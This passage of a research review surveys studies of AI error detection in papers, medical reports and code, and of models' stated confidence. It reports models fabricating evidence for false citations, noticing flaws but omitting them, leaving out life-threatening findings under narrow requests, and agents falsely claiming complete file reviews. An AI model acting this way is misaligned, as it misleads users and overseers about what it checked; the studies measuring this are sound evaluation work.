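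With the ordinary prompt, including the figures lowered Qwen's detection rate from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. Nine of the planted errors were visible only in a figure, and neither model reliably caught any of them by checking the image. Yet both models gave the papers higher scores when the figures were included, so a favourable review that commented on the figures was not a reliable sign of careful checking.

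GPT-5 made up evidence in a similar way in Verma's test. For about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it accepted, it said the page expressly stated something that was not there. In one case, it paraphrased the page as supporting a legal rule that courts must read statements in context, but the page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. When GPT-5 accepted a false citation that included a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time.

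Explanations like these imply a detection rate without stating one. A model that had compared every quotation with the cited page would have caught nearly all the quotations missing from that page. A model's description of how thoroughly it checked therefore needs testing too, and can't replace a measured detection rate.

### Errors noticed but left out of the verdict

A model may also notice an error and not report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested a review system, built on a model with eight billion parameters, on 115 papers with one planted error each. An error counted as caught only if the review listed it as a weakness. The system caught 27% of the errors, compared with 15% to 21% for three other systems built on a model about 50 times as large. Some of the errors it missed appeared in its working log but not in the final review.

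In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found something similar with much shorter texts. They made flawed versions of 1,858 proposals for machine-learning experiments, each typically about 1,050 words, by changing about 2% of the words. For example, the change might give one method more tuning than the methods it was compared with. The model saw both versions of a proposal and had to choose the sounder one.

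Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the models in the full-paper tests, chose correctly in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the model. When models chose the flawed version, they had often noticed the problem but dismissed it as standard practice or accepted the proposal's justification for it.

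Judging a proposal alone was harder. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 scored the original higher than the flawed version in 68.8% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is closer to ordinary review, because a reviewer rarely has a sound version for comparison. Neither figure is a detection rate for whole papers, since the model never had to find errors in a long text.

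Models chose better when told that one of the two versions contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. The improvement is hard to explain as greater suspicion of everything, because the models had to reject exactly one version with or without the hint. But part of it may be chance, because Ebadian and colleagues ran this test on 896 pairs for which at least one of three strong models had failed earlier. Models would probably do somewhat better on such pairs in a second attempt even without help.

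### Whether the error was there to find

Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If the same proportions hold for the whole set, GPT-5.5's detection rate of 71.6% could mean it caught anywhere from 66% to 87% of the valid errors, depending on how many of the ambiguous and invalid ones it flagged.

Planted errors that every model misses are probably less often real errors. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 of their flawed proposals. These reviewers confirmed the flaw in 93% of the cases that at least two of the three strongest models had solved, but in only 66% of those that all three had missed. When strong models all miss an error, researchers should therefore check whether the error is real as well as examine the models.

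Other errors are real but can't be established from the paper alone. To notice a slightly misquoted figure, a reviewer has to know the cited paper or look it up. In astrophysics, Skepthical downloaded the cited papers and caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, which Zubeldia and colleagues attribute partly to the models' better knowledge of that field. General knowledge was enough to detect 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only four of the 45 in astrophysics.

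Alharbi confirmed that every error he planted could be detected, usually because he had left contradicting evidence elsewhere in the paper. The low detection rates therefore reflect failures of the models and prompts. Rates also varied by type of error. Pixtral caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model caught any of the sentences that reversed the direction of a trend.

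Detection rates also depend on which errors researchers keep. Models caught Litvak's first set so easily that he replaced it with a subtler one. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had solved. Because their errors were chosen to be difficult, models would score higher on an unfiltered set.

### One model, rates from 18% to 91%

All three tests with top rates of around 70% or more included GPT-5.5, so its results show how much a single model's rate can vary between tests.

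| Errors | Set-up | GPT-5.5's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, citations | Long instructions | 18% |
| Eight fields, small changes to equations | OpenAIReview | 47% |
| Eight fields, all errors | Single prompt | 60% |
| Psychology, all errors | High reasoning effort | 71% |
| Eight fields, all errors | OpenAIReview | 72% |
| Machine learning, all errors | Long instructions | 81% |
| Machine learning, mathematics | Long instructions | 91% |

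GPT-5.5 detected about 70% of the planted errors in the psychology papers, about 18% of those in astrophysics citations, and about 91% of those in machine learning mathematics. No single self-reported rate could be right for all these conditions, however well the model knew its own abilities.

Even within one field and set-up, the right prediction depends on the mix of errors. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the planted errors when the four types were roughly equally common. If 70% had been citation errors and the rest an equal mix of the other types, it would have caught about 36%. A reviewer with a new paper does not know the mix, and Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type is in published papers. Collections of real errors, such as the benchmark SPOT, include only those that somebody noticed. A useful prediction would therefore need to give a separate rate for each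 type of error and state which instructions, tools and limits on the number of flags it assumes.

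## Models given a narrow task that leave out a visible hazard

The models that checked answer keys, medical notes and research papers were asked to assess the text. People often ask for something narrower, such as a summary of one clause, and the document may contain a serious problem they didn't ask about. A model that doesn't mention the problem may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and failed to report it. A detection rate counts only reported errors, so it doesn't distinguish between these failures. The studies described here measured what models reported, not what they predicted they would report.

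Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow request makes models omit dangers they would otherwise mention. The name refers to inattentional blindness, which made radiologists overlook a gorilla on a chest scan. Each model received the same case with an open instruction and with a narrow one:

gap = R(open) − R(narrow)

R is 1 if the answer mentions the danger and 0 if it doesn't. A model's gap is the average drop in R from the open request to the narrow one, counting only the dangers it reports when asked openly. If a model reports 20 of 24 dangers when asked openly, but only 5 of those 20 under the narrow request, its gap is 15/20, or 75%. The other four dangers don't count because the model may have been unable to recognise them.

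### A lung nodule and a life-threatening finding

Shin built 64 short radiology scenarios by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule (a small growth) with eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and presses on the heart. Four models received each scenario under three different instructions: report all clinically significant findings (open), give a detailed work-up of the nodule (focused), or report the nodule and mention nothing else (exclusive). The table shows how often the answers mentioned the dangerous finding.

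| Model | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Models mentioned hazards less often when given the focused request, with drops of between 47 and 92 percentage points. GPT-4o omitted about as many hazards as its smaller version, so a larger model was not necessarily safer.

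Two LLM judges scored the answers, and Shin, who worked alone, spot-checked their decisions. The judges agreed closely, but they read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and would have missed any warning after that. When Shin repeated the focused request three weeks later and had judges read the complete answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the danger in 19% to 20% of scenarios. Their gap was therefore probably closer to 80 points than 92, although the models may have changed in the meantime. In the repeat, they completed the nodule work-up in 88% and 91% of scenarios, so a general failure to do the task does not explain the omissions.

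The 64 scenarios also provide less evidence than 64 independent ones would, because they share only eight nodules and eight dangers. Allowing for this, Shin estimates that GPT-4o's rate under the focused request is between 0% and 23%, and Haiku's is between 33% and 73%.

The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios. When asked only for the status of the vehicle ahead, the models still mentioned another hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. Shin attributes the difference to more obvious hazards and a less demanding request in the driving scenarios.

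In another test, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. The models reported every danger when asked no such question and almost none when asked one. With three questions, Haiku's reporting rate rose back to 88%, while the OpenAI models' rate stayed at zero. The average answer grew from 189 characters with one question to 1,046 with three. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the number of questions. Both increased together, so the test can't separate their effects, but the result suggests that a brief question about a contract is especially likely to produce an answer without warnings.

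### A star on a chest image

The second experiment resembled the human gorilla studies more closely. Shin made 48 pictures from 12 chest images by placing a yellow star or a translucent disc over the left or right lung. The same four models either counted the pairs of ribs or described everything they saw. The last column gives the gap as Shin defines it, calculated from the published rates and significance tests.

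| Model | Star reported when describing | Star reported when counting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 54% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 50% | 37% |

Counting only the stars that a model reported openly can create a gap by chance. If a model mentioned the star in a random 80% of its answers regardless of the request, then when counting ribs it would omit a fifth of the stars it had reported openly. But it would also mention some stars only when counting ribs, and none of the four models did that.

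The open instruction may have widened the gap, because its wording, "anything unexpected or artificial", was a hint about the object. A plain request to describe the image might have produced fewer reports of it. On images without an added object, GPT-4o still reported seeing an object in 36% of its open answers, while no model did so when counting ribs.

A later audit found that two of the 12 images were not X-rays and that two others were duplicates. Removing them did not change the direction of any comparison. However, stars and discs are not medical findings. In a small trial on real X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it when asked to count ribs. The judges disagreed too often for Shin to calculate reliable rates.

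### The model that kept reporting the danger

Shin then gave 24 of the radiology scenarios to three larger models. All three reported every danger under the open instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 9% of the dangers under the focused request and none under the exclusive one. GPT-5 reported none under either of those two.

GPT-5's result for the focused request is weak evidence. The model often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which left only nine scenarios for comparison. A model that reported the danger 20% of the time would miss all nine about 13% of the time. The result for the exclusive request is stronger evidence because it covers 21 scenarios.

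Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 83% to 96% of scenarios under the narrow instructions. It still reported the danger in 96% of scenarios when Shin prohibited safety caveats and told the model that any mention of another finding would count as a failure. Shin suggests that companies may weight obedience and safety warnings differently in training, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The experiment shows that an average across models would poorly predict how any one of them behaves.

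### A second model that checks for omissions

Shin also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's 24 answers to the focused request, none of which mentioned the danger. Shin asked Sonnet to flag any critical finding that an answer had left out, and it did so for all 24.

The best methods for checking medical notes caught far fewer omissions than Sonnet did, but Sonnet's task was easier because it only had to find one plainly stated emergency in a short description. Sonnet was also given in effect an open request, and the first experiment had shown that it reports nearly all these findings when asked openly. Asking the original model a second, open question might have worked as well, since GPT-4o mini also reported nearly everything under the open instruction.

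On 24 scenarios with no second danger, Sonnet raised three false alerts. None reported a nonexistent emergency. One was an objection to the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and two were objections that the answer didn't mention normal findings. If one answer in 100 omitted a danger and the same rates held, checking 1,000 answers would produce 10 correct alerts and about 124 false ones.

### Whether the models were only following instructions

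Shin argues that following a narrow instruction can lead a model to leave out a visible hazard, just as instructions cause inattentional blindness in people. Viewers miss the gorilla because they have been told to count passes, and in one experiment 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had melanoma. This is Shin's reply to the objection that a model asked only about a nodule has done its job when it describes the nodule.

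The reply does not work for the exclusive request. Nobody told the viewers of the gorilla video to keep quiet about anything else they saw, and when the researchers asked them afterwards, many said they had seen nothing unusual. A viewer who saw the gorilla but was told to state only the number of passes would leave it out to follow the instruction. The 0% rates therefore show that most of the models obeyed a prohibition even when a life was at stake. Whether they should is an important safety question, but the rates don't measure what the models noticed.

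The focused request asks for a detailed work-up of the nodule without prohibiting anything, so a radiologist who saw a tension pneumothorax would be expected to mention it. The models' responses to identical wording also differed widely, so the instruction alone didn't determine the answer.

The focused request can't show whether the models missed the danger or noticed it and didn't report it. Their answers to the open request show that a model can recognise the finding, but those answers came from separate runs, so they don't show that it did so while working on the nodule. The human studies addressed this by questioning viewers after the task. Shin could have asked each model, in the same conversation, whether the description contained anything else of concern, though that question would have prompted the model to look again.

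### Flaws noticed but left out of the answer

Two studies of other kinds of flaws provide more direct evidence of models failing to report them. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in 1,200 maths problems and gave each to 15 models twice, once as an ordinary problem and once with an instruction to check for errors. The models reported between 4% and 41% of the errors without the instruction and between 54% and 78% with it. o4-mini had the largest increase, from 4% to 74%. As with the cross-checking prompt for research papers, these rates cover only faulty texts, so the instruction may also have caused more false alarms.

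In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, and Mariah is described as using both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1 returned to this contradiction repeatedly in its written reasoning. It then used the 182 yards and gave a total without mentioning the conflict, so it plainly failed to report a flaw it had noticed. On the easier problems, o4-mini wrote 2.4 times as much when the problem was flawed, which suggests that the flaws affected its work even when it didn't mention them. But contradictory problems may just take longer to solve.

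*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 654 images paired with instructions that didn't fit them. In one, a product page showed one lipstick brand in its title and another in its specifications. OpenAI's o3 raised the hidden problem in 31% of cases, but answered correctly in 83% when asked about it directly in a yes/no question. GPT-4o's rates were 35% and 65%. The direct questions were easier to get right by luck, because every image had a flaw and so the correct answer was the same throughout each category. A model inclined to say "no" would have done well on some categories.

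For contradictions on a page, the closest case to errors in documents, o3 improved from 25% unprompted to 75% when asked directly. GPT-4o did not improve, going from 32% to 29%. Models can therefore fail to mention a problem for different reasons, and asking directly doesn't remove all of them.

Yan and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning separately from the answer. GPT-4o identified the flaw while reasoning in 41% of cases, but in its answer in only 18%. In at least 23% of cases, then, it identified the flaw but left it out of the answer. In 59% of cases, it didn't mention the flaw in its reasoning, which may mean that it never detected it. The four smaller open-weight models identified the flaw about as often in their answers as in their reasoning, so most of their failures probably happened before they wrote the answer.

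### Ordinary requests and hidden clues

In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three models 300 programming questions that users had posted on the website Stack Overflow. Each question included insecure code but didn't mention the security problem. In one, a programmer wanted to remove stray characters from a list of web addresses, but the code also switched off a check that protects against intercepted connections. All three models fixed the character problem without mentioning the security risk.

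Human readers rather than LLM judges scored the answers. In half of the questions, other users had already pointed out the security problem online, and the models warned about it in 22% to 40% of cases. They warned in only 12% to 17% of the remaining questions, where nobody had pointed out the problem and the researchers had rewritten the code to make it less familiar. The models (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3) are old. The researchers also didn't openly ask them to look for the problem in each question, so the models may have left out some warnings because they couldn't recognise it.

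Newer models still have this difficulty. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that contained a false premise. On average, the models detected the false premise 52% of the time when they weren't prompted to look for it. When they detected it, they could usually locate the flaw and respond sensibly.

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test by name, since it also refers to inattentional blindness. It has 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each question states one condition, and the story contains a clue that also affects the answer. The correct option fits both. The best of 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it 68% of the time. Across all the models, 9% to 21% of choices fitted the stated condition but not the clue.

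Cai and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, the 43% of stories for which Gemini answered every question correctly. Most of the drop from 68% comes from this stricter scoring. Stories have 3.3 questions on average, so if errors were independent, Gemini would have answered every question correctly for only about 27% of stories.

*MixRea* is also less about narrow requests than its link to the gorilla experiment suggests. The instructions tell the model to choose the option that fits both the question and the story, so it has a reason to use the clue. Models still did noticeably worse with two openly stated conditions than with one, so part of the difficulty is combining information. Models also choose among four options, so they cannot report something the question left out. Cai and colleagues found that models handled the hidden clues well when they had nothing else to reason about, but unlike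 Shin, they did not check this item by item.

### Predicting a narrow answer from an open one

A model that judged itself by what it can report when asked an open question would badly overestimate what it reports under a narrow request. In the radiology scenarios, GPT-4o would predict a detection rate near 100%, but its measured rate under the narrow request was 8%, or about 20% when the judges read complete answers. That is an overestimate of 80 to 92 percentage points. Haiku would overestimate its rate by about 47 points, and Opus 4.8 by at most 17. People make a similar mistake when they underestimate how much looking for a change helps them notice it.

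Shin did not ask the models for such predictions, so it is unknown whether they would make this mistake. A model told to report only the nodule could correctly predict that it will mention nothing else, but the patient would still be in danger. A model's response to the focused request should be harder to predict, because the wording neither asks for other findings nor rules them out.

The wording of the self-assessment question matters too. A model asked whether it would notice a tension pneumothorax could truthfully answer yes and still leave it out of the report. To learn what a user will receive, a researcher has to show the model the exact request and ask what its answer will mention. The detection rates for research papers don't show how often the same models would mention a faulty statistic when asked only to shorten an abstract.

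## The confidence models state while reviewing

A model reviewing a document can state its confidence as a number, such as 9 out of 10. Several studies collected such numbers. Depending on the study, the number referred to a verdict on a document, a rating of a paper's quality, or one of the model's own decisions. Most of the studies also measured how often the model was right. None asked the model to estimate what share of the errors it had caught, or to make a prediction before the task. The next section covers such predictions.

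### Errors that the authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of real errors in published research. It contains 83 papers, nearly all from 2024 or later, with 91 errors that the papers' authors acknowledged in reply to a critic or by withdrawing the paper. The errors include 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures. The models received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error and its location.

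Ten models reviewed each paper eight times. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a detection rate of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. No other model caught more than about 10% of the errors. All ten models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer models have reached much higher detection rates on planted errors.

The precision figures are probably too low, because any flag that matched no acknowledged error counted as wrong. Son and colleagues consider this a minor problem. In their case studies, they found only one genuine error missing from the list, a wrong unit that made a surface area 10,000 times too small. But one of the papers argues that human emissions of carbon dioxide are negligible, and its only acknowledged error is a wrong logarithm. o3 flagged the logarithm, and also flagged the paper for confusing how long a single molecule stays in the air (a few years) with how long a raised concentration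 lasts (centuries). Climate scientists make the same criticism, yet SPOT counts it as a false flag.

### A confidence score that no model stated

Son and colleagues also compared each model's success with what they call its "self-estimated confidence". No model estimated anything. They calculated this confidence from the eight runs. If c of the runs found a particular error, the probability that at least one of K runs, picked at random from the eight, found it is

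p = 1 − C(8 − c, K) / C(8, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An error that two of the eight runs found has a p of 25% for K = 1 and 79% for K = 4. The model's confidence is the average of p over all the known errors.

The confidence values were mostly close to zero. Out of 498 combinations of a model and a paper, only two reached full confidence, both from o3. The low values show only that models rarely found the same error repeatedly. They don't measure how confident a model was that its review was complete. A model that missed an error in all eight runs would score zero even if it reported each time that it was certain it had missed nothing.

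The comparison with success has the same problem. Son and colleagues measured success as pass@4, the share of errors found in at least one of four runs, and concluded that the models were poorly calibrated because pass@4 correlated only weakly with confidence. But they calculated both pass@4 and confidence from the same eight runs. If K = 4, average confidence is the same quantity as pass@4, so the two should agree for any model. If K = 1, confidence will be lower because one run finds fewer errors than four. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model overestimates itself with either value of K.

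The repeated runs do help show what a second check would add. o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four. The second figure would also be 18.4% if o3 had found the same errors every time, and 56% if every error had an 18.4% chance of being found in each run. The actual figure is between the two, so repeating the review did find new errors, whereas the models in Litvak's test of psychology papers found nothing new when they repeated theirs.

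Agreement between runs could still serve as a kind of confidence if researchers calculated it for every flag. A user could then see whether flags that recur in most runs are more often correct. SPOT's score covers only the known errors, so it leaves out wrong flags, including any that a model repeats in every run.

### A withdrawn paper with no errors reported

SPOT's instructions also required each model to state whether the paper contained an error. An answer of "false" means that the paper contains no error, which is the stronger of the two readings of "no other discrepancies found".

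One case study shows how such a claim can be wrong. A mathematics paper had been withdrawn because it unintentionally relied on an unstated assumption, without which one of its theorems did not hold. o3 first flagged several faults that came from converting the paper's formulas into text. After Son and colleagues improved the conversion, o3 reported that the paper had no errors, although the theorem still lacked the condition it needed.

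For a second withdrawn mathematics paper, both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported errors only in Section 3, the one part that the real gap did not affect. Neither review flagged the two theorems that failed, so a mathematician who checked the reported errors and found that they were not errors might conclude that the paper was sound.

These are single reviews, so they can't show how often models give false assurance, but they do show that cleaner input can make a review more misleading. The first review of the paper with the hidden assumption was full of false flags, which would at least have made a reader recheck the formulas, while the second gave the reader no reason to do so.

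### Nearly every verdict rated 4 or 5

Models did state their confidence in a test on hospital reports. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) used reports on PET/CT scans, which combine images of anatomy and metabolic activity and help doctors assess cancer. Each report has a detailed section of findings and a short conclusion. The researchers used 3,000 real reports, unchanged, as controls and made 8,500 flawed versions by changing only the conclusion. Some changes swapped left and right or mild and severe, while others substituted another patient's conclusion.

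Three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) judged whether each conclusion agreed with the findings and rated their confidence in that verdict from 1 to 5. The prompt defined 5 as "very well supported" by the evidence and called for a 1 or 2 when the evidence was ambiguous.

More than 99% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none was below 3. With this prompt, Llama caught 94% of the flawed reports but also flagged 39% of the clean ones. Most of those false alarms must have been rated 4 or 5, because so few verdicts were rated lower.

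Verdicts with higher ratings were generally more accurate, but the ratings would be of little practical help. A hospital that sent every verdict rated 3 or lower to a second reader would send fewer than one in a hundred, although the models got far more than that wrong.

Asking the models to rate their confidence also changed their verdicts. The table compares Llama's and Gemma's verdicts with and without that request in an otherwise identical prompt.

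| Model | Flawed reports caught, no rating requested | Flawed reports caught, rating requested | Clean reports flagged, no rating requested | Clean reports flagged, rating requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 94.3% | 27.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 79.4% | 18.1% | 14.9% |

When the prompt asked for a confidence rating, Llama became more willing to flag reports and Gemma became less willing. A rating therefore describes the review in which the model gave it, and may not describe the review a user gets from a prompt that doesn't ask for one.

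### Probabilities that cover missed errors

Warr and colleagues also used a second measure that did not rely on the models' stated confidence. Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The models had to answer "true" if the conclusion was consistent and "false" if it was not, so the researchers took the probability of "false" as the model's probability that the report contained an error. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities.

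They did the same for four specialised models, small networks with 6 to 94 million parameters that they had trained on about 25,000 reports from the same hospitals.

| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
| Specialised models with 6, 8 or 12 layers | 0.027–0.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.137 |
| Specialised model with 4 layers | 0.165 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.185 |

The comparison favours the specialised models, because their training included the same kinds of altered conclusions as the test. When the researchers withheld certain word pairs, such as "mild" and "severe", from training, the detection rate for errors with those words fell by 1.5 to 26 percentage points in the two models they tested. The specialised models might therefore not be as well calibrated on unfamiliar errors.

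This ECE covers missed errors as well as flags, because the model gave a probability of error for every report, including those it didn't flag. With the prompt used for the calibration test, Gemma missed 41% of the flawed reports. At least 80% of its probabilities were below 10% or above 90%, so it must have been very confident in at least a third of its misses, giving those reports a probability of error below 10%.

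Even good calibration depends on how common errors are. In the test, 74% of the reports contained an error. The specialised model with six layers caught 95% of these and flagged 6% of the clean reports, so 98% of its flags were correct. If only 4% of a hospital's reports contained such an error, the same rates would produce about 38 correct flags and 56 false ones per 1,000 reports, so only 40% of the flags would be correct. A probability of 98%, accurate in the test, would be far too high in that hospital, even though the model's ability to detect errors hadn't changed.

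Seven of the test reports happened to contain real errors that clinicians later corrected. The best specialised model and Llama each caught four. Both missed the one omission, a negation the radiologist had left out.

### High scores that were too low

The models checking scan reports gave high ratings and were often wrong. But high ratings are not necessarily overconfident, as a study of cancer treatment records shows. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini sort patients' treatments into "lines of therapy", which are stages of treatment. A new line usually begins when a doctor changes the drugs, but the sorting is difficult because some changes, such as a planned transplant, can belong to the existing line. The researchers work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, which needs these classifications to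 choose comparable patients for studies.

The model decided at each change whether a new line had begun, and scored from 0 to 10 how likely a clinician would be to agree. These scores reflected its confidence in its own decisions, not about errors in someone else's document. But the researchers used them to work out how much error remains after people have checked part of the work, which also matters in document review.

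The model gave 96% of its decisions a confidence score of 8 or higher. Clinicians had already classified all 136 patients, and they agreed with 724 of the model's 780 initial decisions, or 93%. Scores of 8 or 9 were therefore not too high on average, but they were poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones. At most about 31 decisions scored below 8, so even if all of them were wrong, about 25 of the 56 wrong decisions must have scored 8 or higher. The model made three mistakes in 488 switches to a different class of drug, but got eight of 17 decisions wrong when a patient repeated a particular two-drug combination.

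Oni and colleagues then turned the scores into an estimate of remaining error in two steps:

confidence in a patient = product of the scores (as probabilities) for all that patient's decisions

remaining error = sum of (1 − confidence) over all unchecked patients / number of all patients

The second step is to add up the probabilities for passages a reviewer did not flag. In a simulation, clinicians checked the patients with the lowest confidence first. The estimated remaining error fell to 5% after they had checked 84% of the patients, 21 percentage points later than the actual error did. Only 24% of the unchecked patients with a confidence below 50% had any wrong decision, whereas a calibrated model would have been wrong about more than half of them. The scores therefore overestimated the remaining error, while a reviewer that believes it has caught nearly everything underestimates it.

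Part of this may come from multiplying the scores. Patients had 5.7 decisions each on average. If the model scores six decisions at 9 out of 10, the product is 53%. At the actual accuracy of 93%, it would be 64%. Multiplying therefore turns small underestimates for each decision into a large one for the patient. The product is also accurate only if mistakes are independent. If they tend to cluster in a few patients, more patients have no mistakes than the product implies. The researchers could have asked the model directly how likely it was that every decision for a patient was right.

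The scores did help in choosing which patients to check first. If clinicians had started with the patients whose scores gave the lowest confidence, they would have needed to check 62% of all patients to bring the actual error down to 5%, compared with 82% in random order. But because most scores were nearly the same, the product of a patient's scores depended mainly on the number of decisions. Checking the patients with the longest histories first might have worked about as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

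Oni and colleagues got better results by ignoring the model's confidence scores. Their method groups similar treatment changes and counts how often clinicians have reversed the model's decisions in each group. It brought the error down to 5% after clinicians had checked 45% of the patients. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.058, compared with 0.278 for the model's scores. Like those scores, it overestimated the remaining error, but by much less. The method works only where people keep checking similar decisions, so it could work for a company that reviews many contracts of the same kind, but not for someone with a single unusual document.

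### Confidence in the rating of a paper

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) had open-weight models rate papers and state their confidence in each rating. The papers came from a website that publishes conference reviews. Five models rated each paper's idea from its title, keywords and abstract, and the same five and four others also rated papers from the full text. The study compared the models' confidence with their error, measured as the distance from the human reviewers' rating on a 10-point scale.

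The models' confidence ranged from about 0.5 to 1 with only the abstract and rose to between 0.7 and 1 with the full text. The table shows how the average error changed for the five models that did both tasks.

| Model | Average error, abstract | Average error, full text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.73 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.84 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.90 | 2.82 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 3.26 | 3.17 |
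| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B | 3.50 | 3.09 |

Averaged over the five models, the error fell only from 3.05 to 2.99 points. Having the whole paper made the models more confident but hardly brought their ratings closer to those of the human reviewers. The models rated the idea in the first task and the whole paper in the second, but the researchers compared both sets of ratings with the same kind of human rating.

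The models' ratings were especially inaccurate for weak papers. For papers that people rated 3 or lower, the models' average error was between about 4.5 and 6.2 points, nearly always because their ratings were too high. For papers that people rated 7 or higher, the average error was about 1 point or less. Much of this difference arises because the models gave nearly every paper a high rating. A model that rated every paper 8 would also be close to the human ratings for good papers and far from them for bad ones.

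Akella and colleagues also measured another form of confidence in two of the models: how predictable each token of a review was to the model that wrote it. On average, the models had fewer than 1.4 plausible choices for each token. This shows high confidence in how a review should be worded, but not necessarily in whether its criticisms are right. A fluent review could therefore mislead a reader about how carefully the model checked the paper.

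More recent models also tend to state high confidence. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with the human reviewers of 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences. Most models stated about 0.3 to 0.8 points more confidence than the people did, and two Qwen models exceeded them by more than a point at some conferences. GPT-5.4 rated papers from one of the conferences about half a point lower than people did, and even models this strict could state more confidence than the human reviewers.

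This comparison didn't test whether the models were accurate enough to justify stating more confidence than people, so it doesn't show that they were overconfident. People and models may also interpret the question about confidence differently. A human reviewer may report low confidence because the paper is outside their field, while a model has no single field of expertise to compare the paper with.

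Neither study measured missed errors, because neither had a record of the errors in the papers. Suppose a paper contains three faulty calculations that nobody has noticed. The human reviewers rate it 6, and so does the model, with 90% confidence. The model's rating error is zero and its confidence looks justified, although it missed all three errors. If another model with the same confidence finds the errors and rates the paper 2, its rating is four points off and it looks overconfident. Human ratings are a weak standard for catching errors, since reviewers for the British Medical Journal found only about a third of the major errors planted in papers. Researchers could test how confidence in a rating relates to missed errors by asking for the same ratings on papers with planted errors and on clean controls.

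### Whether confidence can predict which errors a model catches

Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that confidence signals predict which errors a model detects in its own work. When a model checks its own answers, users could use these signals to tell which ones most need a second look.

The finding may not extend to a document that somebody else wrote. When a model answers a question, it may be less sure of some answers than of others, and the unsure ones are natural places to look for mistakes. A contract comes with no record of which parts its writer was unsure about. If somebody has changed a payment period from 30 days to 60, the model could read the sentence without any sign of doubt, because both numbers are ordinary and the person who made the change may have been completely certain of it. An omission is even harder to catch, because there is no passage for the model to be unsure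 about.

Predicting which errors a model will detect also differs from predicting how many it will detect. Suppose a model catches four of ten errors, having given those four a 95% chance of detection and the other six 85%. It ranked them perfectly but expected to catch about nine. The same model could give a user good advice on which passages to check first and still badly overestimate how many errors it had caught.

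Researchers could test whether the finding extends to other people's documents by planting the same errors in a text the model wrote and in one a person wrote. They would also need to include errors the model made itself, because it didn't make the planted ones, even those in its own text. If confidence predicted detection only for the model's own errors, its record of catching them would not predict how well it reviews other people's work.

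## Predictions models make about their own performance

A study could directly test whether a model overestimates its reviewing ability by comparing the detection rate it predicts in advance with its measured rate. Five searches of the preprint archive arXiv in October 2026 found no study that did this, although one may exist elsewhere, such as in a medical journal. Researchers have compared predicted with measured success in programming, trivia and tests of behaviour. This is only indirect evidence about document review, because a model may predict its success at programming more or less accurately than its success at proofreading.

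### Agents that claimed to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, came close to a direct test. They gave 12 models five sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service and a collection of mathematical proofs, and planted one to four defects in each set. The models worked as agents, opening files and running commands on their own, so a log recorded what each one had read. A file counted as opened if the model had received at least one line found only in that file.

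The agent left at least one file unopened in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In 53% of those runs, it still claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the unopened files.

| Run | Planted defects reported |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 68% |
| Left files unopened, claimed a complete review | 42% |
| Left files unopened, didn't mention it | 58% |
| Left files unopened, admitted it | 23% |

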